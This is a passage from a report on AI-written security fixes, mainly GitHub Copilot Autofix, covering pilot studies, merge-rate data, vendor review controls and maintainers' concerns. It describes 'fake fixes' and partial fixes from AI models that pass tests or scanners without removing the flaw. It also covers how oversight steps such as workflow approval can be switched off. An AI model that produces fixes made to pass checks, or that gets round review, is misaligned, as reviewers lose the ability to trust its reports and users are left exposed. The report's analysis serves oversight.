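The studies so far leave out the developer who decides what to do with a suggestion. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that includes this person and piloted it with eight PhD students. Each student had 20 minutes per flaw, and repaired two by hand and two with help from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. The students could run one set of tests as often as they liked. The researchers then ran a second, hidden set of security tests on the final answers.

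| | By hand | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Passed all security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed functional tests but failed a security test | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The researchers had expected the model to produce more of the fixes in the last row, which they call fake fixes. The pilot found fewer, but it was too small to settle the question, and the difference was not statistically significant. One student also got around the rules by using a different model. For the main study, the researchers plan to recruit 60 freelance developers, allow 30 minutes per flaw and also offer newer models.

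The study's results may not carry over directly to Autofix, because participants have to find the flaw before they can repair it. The students in the pilot said they understood little about the vulnerabilities and trusted the model's output without much checking. Professionals were more critical in an earlier study by Steenhoek and colleagues (2025), summarised by Biolo and colleagues. Seventeen developers tried a GPT-4 plug-in on production code, and only 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems.

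### What maintainers merge

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how open-source projects handled security work by five coding agents. They started with about 33,600 pull requests that the agents had opened on popular GitHub projects up to the third quarter of 2025, then used a keyword search and a manual check to narrow these to 1,293 that concerned security. The "Copilot" in this data is GitHub's general coding agent, not Autofix.

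Maintainers merged 61.5% of the closed security-related pull requests and 77.3% of the other closed ones. The security-related ones stayed open for a median of 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the rest. Siddiq and colleagues attribute these gaps to closer human scrutiny.

Much of the difference in merge rates comes from which agents did the security work. OpenAI's Codex opened most of the pull requests in the collection, and maintainers merged about 86% of its work whether or not it concerned security. But Codex did little security work, so it mainly raises the average for non-security pull requests. Comparing each agent's security work with its own other work, and weighting the agents by how much security work they did, shrinks the gap from 16 percentage points to about four. The difference in review time could have a similar cause.

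The merge rates most relevant to Autofix are lower than the average. Maintainers merged 54% of the pull requests that fixed a specific vulnerability. They merged just under 50% of Copilot's security pull requests, compared with 55.5% of its other pull requests. The Copilot agent was apparently an earlier version of the one that now runs agentic autofix, and it usually worked from an existing project issue. Pixee advertises a much higher merge rate of 76%, but it filters its fixes first and counts dependency updates.

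Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) drew on the same collection in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, so their study is not an independent sample. They used different keywords and had a Gemini model check the matches, which left 675 pull requests. Maintainers had merged 52.4% of these, but 102 were still open. Excluding those, the merge rate is 61.8%, almost the same as the January study's 61.5%.

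Rabbi and colleagues also scanned the code for security problems before and after each change, using Semgrep, another static analysis tool. Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) added at least one new finding. Their breakdown by agent and outcome implies that 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%) did so. Maintainers' decisions therefore had almost nothing to do with whether a change added a finding. Some findings may be false alarms, and over a third concern inefficient text-matching patterns, which can let an attacker slow a program down.

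Rejection is also weak evidence that a fix is bad. Rabbi and colleagues found that pull requests often failed because of inactivity or missing tests. A merge rate can show whether maintainers find an agent's work acceptable, but neither study gives much reason to treat it as a measure of security.

### Signs of AI in published security fixes

The newest field study, *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), examined GitHub's reviewed security advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities in open-source packages. It searched the commits that each advisory cites for signs of AI use, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. The share of advisories with such signs rose from 0.05% in 2024 to 1.0% in 2025 and 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. From July to September 2026, the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%.

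These figures probably understate AI use, since developers don't have to credit a tool and some ways of merging erase the credit. They can also overstate it. The researchers removed 29 advisories because their rules had misclassified two human contributors named Devin as the coding agent of that name. In 21 of the remaining 469 advisories, the only sign of AI use was that the commit added instructions or settings for an agent, which doesn't show that an agent wrote the fix.

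Segal and colleagues did not measure the quality of the fixes. Some of the commits may not contain the fix, because advisories also cite tests and copies of a fix for older versions. The vulnerabilities were about as severe as others from the same months, with 53% rated high or critical compared with 50% of the others, so developers are not reserving AI for minor flaws. Among the 448 advisories with a direct credit to AI, Claude appears in 306 and Copilot in 57. The researchers' search rules include the phrase "Copilot Autofix", but the Copilot count also includes GitHub's other Copilot tools.

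## The review that vendors require and what practitioners object to

GitHub relies on a human reviewer to catch bad fixes. In its application card, GitHub tells developers to:

- review each suggestion before accepting it, and check that it fixes the vulnerability without changing what the code is meant to do;
- confirm, after committing the fix or an edited version of it, that the project's continuous integration (CI) tests still pass (these are automatic tests that run on each proposed change);
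- confirm that the alert shows as resolved before merging;
- verify that any dependency the fix adds or updates is secure and supported.

GitHub also advises teams to set up CI tests before enabling Autofix. But Autofix is on by default wherever CodeQL runs, so a team with no tests can receive suggestions before reading that advice.

The card lists the ways a suggestion can go wrong. The examples and the last column below are illustrations added for this report and don't come from GitHub.

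| Failure GitHub warns of | What it could look like in the web shop | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax, or an edit in the wrong place | The new query line lands outside its function | Running the code |
| Changed behaviour | The order lookup returns only the latest order | A test with a customer who has several orders |
| Partial fix | The redirect check rejects `attacker.test` but accepts `example.com.attacker.test` | A careful reader, or a test that tries that attack |
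| New vulnerability | An error message shows visitors the database's table names | A CodeQL rescan, if a query covers that flaw |
| Unsupported, insecure or invented dependency | The fix adds a plausible-sounding package that an attacker has published | Looking up the package and its publisher |

Review matters most when a fix is partial, because a partial fix can pass both the tests and the scanner. GitHub also warns about overreliance, in which people accept wrong output mainly because the mistakes can be hard to detect.

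### What the product enforces

GitHub describes several controls on approving changes, but none that checks whether anyone has read the code. In the original Autofix, the only built-in step is for a developer to accept the suggestion, and they can commit it seconds after it appears.

The agentic version has more controls because it runs on the Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the cloud agent can push to only one branch and never directly to the default branch. Its fix therefore has to go through a pull request.

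Whether a second person has to approve that pull request depends on the repository. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says more broadly that the requester can't approve the pull request. If the team requires no approvals, the developer who assigned the alert can presumably merge the fix alone.

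CI tests have a separate control. Many projects run their tests as GitHub Actions workflows, and by default these don't start on Copilot's changes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". This step is mainly meant to protect passwords and other secrets that a workflow can reach, but it also means a reviewer who opens a new pull request from the agent may find no CI results yet. Administrators can remove the step, though GitHub warns in its guide to the agent's settings that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

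Teams can also use rules to block a merge while a code scanning alert is open. These rules can't block a merge over findings from AI Scan, the scanner that uses a language model, because GitHub treats those findings as advisory. AI Scan also skips pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a project from which outsiders usually contribute. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can’t Cover*, concludes that teams still need their own clear review policies.

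GitHub may be relaxing human control over the last step, the merge. Its card for the agents says that users of the Copilot desktop app can inspect the work before "enabling agent merge". The name suggests that the agent then completes the merge, although a person has to turn the option on.

### Patching agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

All three large AI laboratories launched their own patching agents with a human reviewer in the process, but they differ in who that reviewer is.

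In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. At the time, Google's researchers had contributed 72 of its fixes to open-source projects. They reviewed every patch before submitting it, and the project's maintainers then reviewed it themselves and decided whether to accept it.

OpenAI launched Aardvark the same month and has since renamed it Codex Security. It tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, then attached a patch for a person to review and apply with one click. Anthropic released Claude Code Security as a limited preview in February 2026 and promised that it would apply nothing without a developer's approval. OpenAI and Anthropic staff don't check these patches before customers get them, so if an open-source project uses either product on its own code, its maintainers are the first reviewers.

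### Complaints about reports and complaints about fixes

Many of open-source maintainers' complaints about AI and security concern bug reports. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes the effect on QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computers. The number of reports began to rise around March 2026. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes. Another report, nearly 4,000 words long, described how a deliberately corrupted data stream makes the receiving program abort. Bennée found the text persuasive but couldn't tell whether the problem was critical.

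Other projects have had similar trouble. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation behind many open-source cloud projects, estimates that evaluating one low-quality report takes hours to days. According to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026), GitHub itself split its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports. As head of security for the Go programming language, Valsorda used to teach new team members that maintainers may ignore ordinary issues but owe something to a researcher who reports a flaw in confidence. He reconsiders that rule in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*.

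These are not objections to Autofix. A maintainer who uses Autofix has chosen to run the scanner, and the fix comes with an existing alert. AI-written code sent by strangers is closer to the problem described by the people who read the reports. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes a GitHub post about limits on pull requests by Nicholas Tindle, a maintainer of the open-source agent project AutoGPT. Tindle is more willing to look at a contribution when its sender hasn't just opened five to ten worthless ones. That complaint covers all code, not only security fixes.

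A valid vulnerability report can be a burden too, because somebody has to write the fix. Neil (2026), a software maintainer, describes delaying features and releases to verify and repair exploitable flaws in code that nobody had looked at in years. Maintainers in that position would welcome a good AI-written fix.

### Reviewers may approve what looks plausible

Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, was using Autofix in autumn 2024. Middleton told TechTarget, in *GitHub Copilot Autofix expands as AI snags software delivery*, that it was "sometimes astonishingly good" but at other times did unexpected things or would have broken other functions. Veradigm therefore had capable people read the code and tested it as much as possible. This works only if the reviewers and tests can catch a convincing mistake. The students in the small trial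 by Biolo and colleagues trusted the model's output without much checking.

David Strauss, chief technology officer of the web hosting company Pantheon, doubted that adding an automated reviewer would help. He told TechTarget that a model that can recognise an error will usually have avoided it when writing the code, and that a different model may miss the same errors because its training was so similar. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, added that the cost of checking one model with another could cancel the savings.

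GitHub's main reply is that the agent tests its work. Marcelo Oliveira, the GitHub vice-president whom Zorz interviewed in November 2026, said it reruns the detection engines and the project's tests. This partly answers Strauss's objection, because CodeQL and a test suite are not language models and don't share a model's blind spots. It doesn't help with AI Scan, which is a language model, or with a partial fix like the redirect check, which can pass both CodeQL and the tests.

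The written explanation in the agent's pull request should help a reviewer who knows the code. But in Bennée's experience with bug reports, a fluent explanation can make a weak case look strong and takes time to read. A reviewer could guard against this by reading the diff before the explanation.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

Zorz gave Oliveira the example of an agent that opens 2,000 pull requests overnight. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks for one full-time reviewer. Thurai made a similar point in 2024, citing an industry survey in which 75% of respondents used AI to write code but fewer than 60% used it for debugging, code review and writing tests. In his view, automating half of the process while the other half lags behind "won't end well".

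Oliveira replied that the agent doesn't have to deliver 2,000 pull requests at once, because security campaigns group the fixes and the customer sets the pace. He advised security chiefs to confirm that old alerts are real and remove duplicates first, so that the backlog of alerts doesn't just become a backlog of pull requests. They should then rank the rest by whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can reach it in the running application, and how much the affected system matters to the business. Every fix, he said, should come with evidence that it removes the weakness and breaks nothing.

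This advice is sensible, but it doesn't reduce the number of fixes someone has to read. Oliveira also suggested batching the agent's fixes to make review more efficient. At 25 alerts per pull request, the 2,000 fixes would fit into 80 pull requests. A reviewer would still have to check every fix, but would open fewer pages and wait for fewer test runs.

Google Cloud's DORA research group warned about large batches of changes in its 2024 report on software delivery. According to TechTarget, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, which reflects how often changes fail or need rework. DORA suggested this was because AI had made it easy to produce bigger changes, which are slower to deliver and more likely to cause problems. A survey can't establish that, and the tools have changed a great deal since 2024. The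 concern still applies to a pull request with 25 unrelated security fixes, and a team can avoid it by grouping only alerts that need the same repair.

GitHub and Microsoft have tried another approach, in which their own staff do much of the checking before maintainers see anything. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. They were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. A Chinese-language account, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the steps:

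1. A Microsoft security model called MAI Cyber scanned the code.
2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific remedy.
4. The project's maintainers received a private report with the suggested repair.

The manual checks took the team about two days per project on average. By 15 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in an official release. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report, and that the checked reports were much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said the bottleneck had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depended on the maintainers' limited time.

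The pilot suggests that maintainers will act on AI findings after experts have filtered them. It provides little evidence about AI-written patches, because people checked the findings and prepared the remedies. It also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the flaws the maintainers would have fixed after an ordinary report. The projects all came from a fund that GitHub runs for open-source security, so their maintainers may be more responsive than most. Microsoft paid seven specialists to check the findings and prepare the remedies, and most open-source projects can't expect that.

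Two other efforts show how much work remains after bugs are found. FORGE Lab used the same system, codenamed MDASH, on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes from the 59 reports. The security company Trail of Bits publishes a running count for an AI-assisted initiative that has reported 2,036 potential bugs across 70 open-source codebases. Projects have merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes are waiting for a decision. The other 1,357, two-thirds of the total, apparently have no proposed fix yet, though maintainers may have closed some as invalid.

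Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, plans to help with the fixing itself. Its Project Lightwell, discussed in July on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), would combine AI agents with Red Hat engineers who already work with open-source projects. The project would therefore provide reviewers as well as fixes, which a tool alone does not.

### Closing alerts may replace reducing risk

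An alert count is easy to track, and an agent can lower it quickly, so teams may prioritize the alerts that are easiest to close. Closing a hundred alerts in an internal test tool may protect customers less than fixing one vulnerability in a login page.

Oliveira largely accepts this objection. He prefers to measure high-risk exposure rather than mean time to remediate, and he told Zorz that teams should expand their use of the agent when that exposure falls "without unacceptable regressions", not because the agent can produce more changes.

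GitHub's other material is less consistent on this. The application card advises customers to check the dashboard's total of Autofix suggestions, which rises with use whether or not the code gets safer. GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026) presents the agent as a way to "burn down findings" in a backlog, 25 at a time. It covers quality problems, where a wrong priority does less harm, but the security version has the same bulk selection. A team that wants to follow Oliveira's advice has to rank the alerts before selecting them.

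### Developers may lose the skill to judge fixes

Birgitta Böckeler, a software developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, kept notes on where she had to step in while working with coding agents. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, she reports that she corrected and steered the agent all the time, even in sessions that went well, and often decided not to commit its changes. She concludes that developers need to preserve and train the skills to do this. Her examples come from general programming, and agents have improved a lot since she wrote in 2025. But her argument still applies if agents make fewer errors, because people who step in less often get less practice at recognising when they should.

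Security fixes are hard to review because many developers lack the skill to judge them. GitHub offers Autofix partly to help these developers, but it also asks them to decide whether the suggested fix is secure. A developer who didn't know that joining strings into a database command was dangerous may accept a parameterised query with good reason, because the explanation is simple and the fix is standard. The same developer is much less likely to notice what is wrong with a `startswith` check on a web address.

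GitHub partly addresses this objection by including a plain-language explanation with each suggestion, so a developer who reads it could learn about the flaw while fixing it. GitHub could study whether developers do learn this way or accept the fix without reading the explanation, but apparently it hasn't. In the meantime, a company could ask a security specialist to approve fixes for the kinds of flaw its developers know least about, such as faulty permission checks.

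### Who answers for a bad patch

Zorz asked Oliveira who is responsible for the incident when an AI-written patch fixes one flaw and introduces another unnoticed: the developer who merged it, the security team that turned the feature on, or GitHub. Oliveira answered that "GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes we suggest" and that customers decide what to merge, as with any other code change.

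That division makes clear who decides but leaves the consequences vague. Oliveira did not say what GitHub would owe a customer whose shop leaked its orders because of a bad suggestion. He described accountability as regularly testing against real vulnerabilities and continuing to improve the product. GitHub's card for its agents makes the user "responsible for reviewing and validating" what the cloud agent produces, and in practice the customer has to deal with any incident.

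Oliveira's answer also leaves open which of the customer's employees is responsible. For the agentic version, GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the person who started the task as co-author, and the commit message links to a log of the agent's session. An investigator can therefore find out who asked for a fix and how the agent arrived at it. But the co-author may be a security manager who assigned 25 alerts from a list and never saw the code, while a developer on another team approved the result. A company can settle who is responsible before it turns the agent on by naming the person who must understand each fix and giving that person time to read it.
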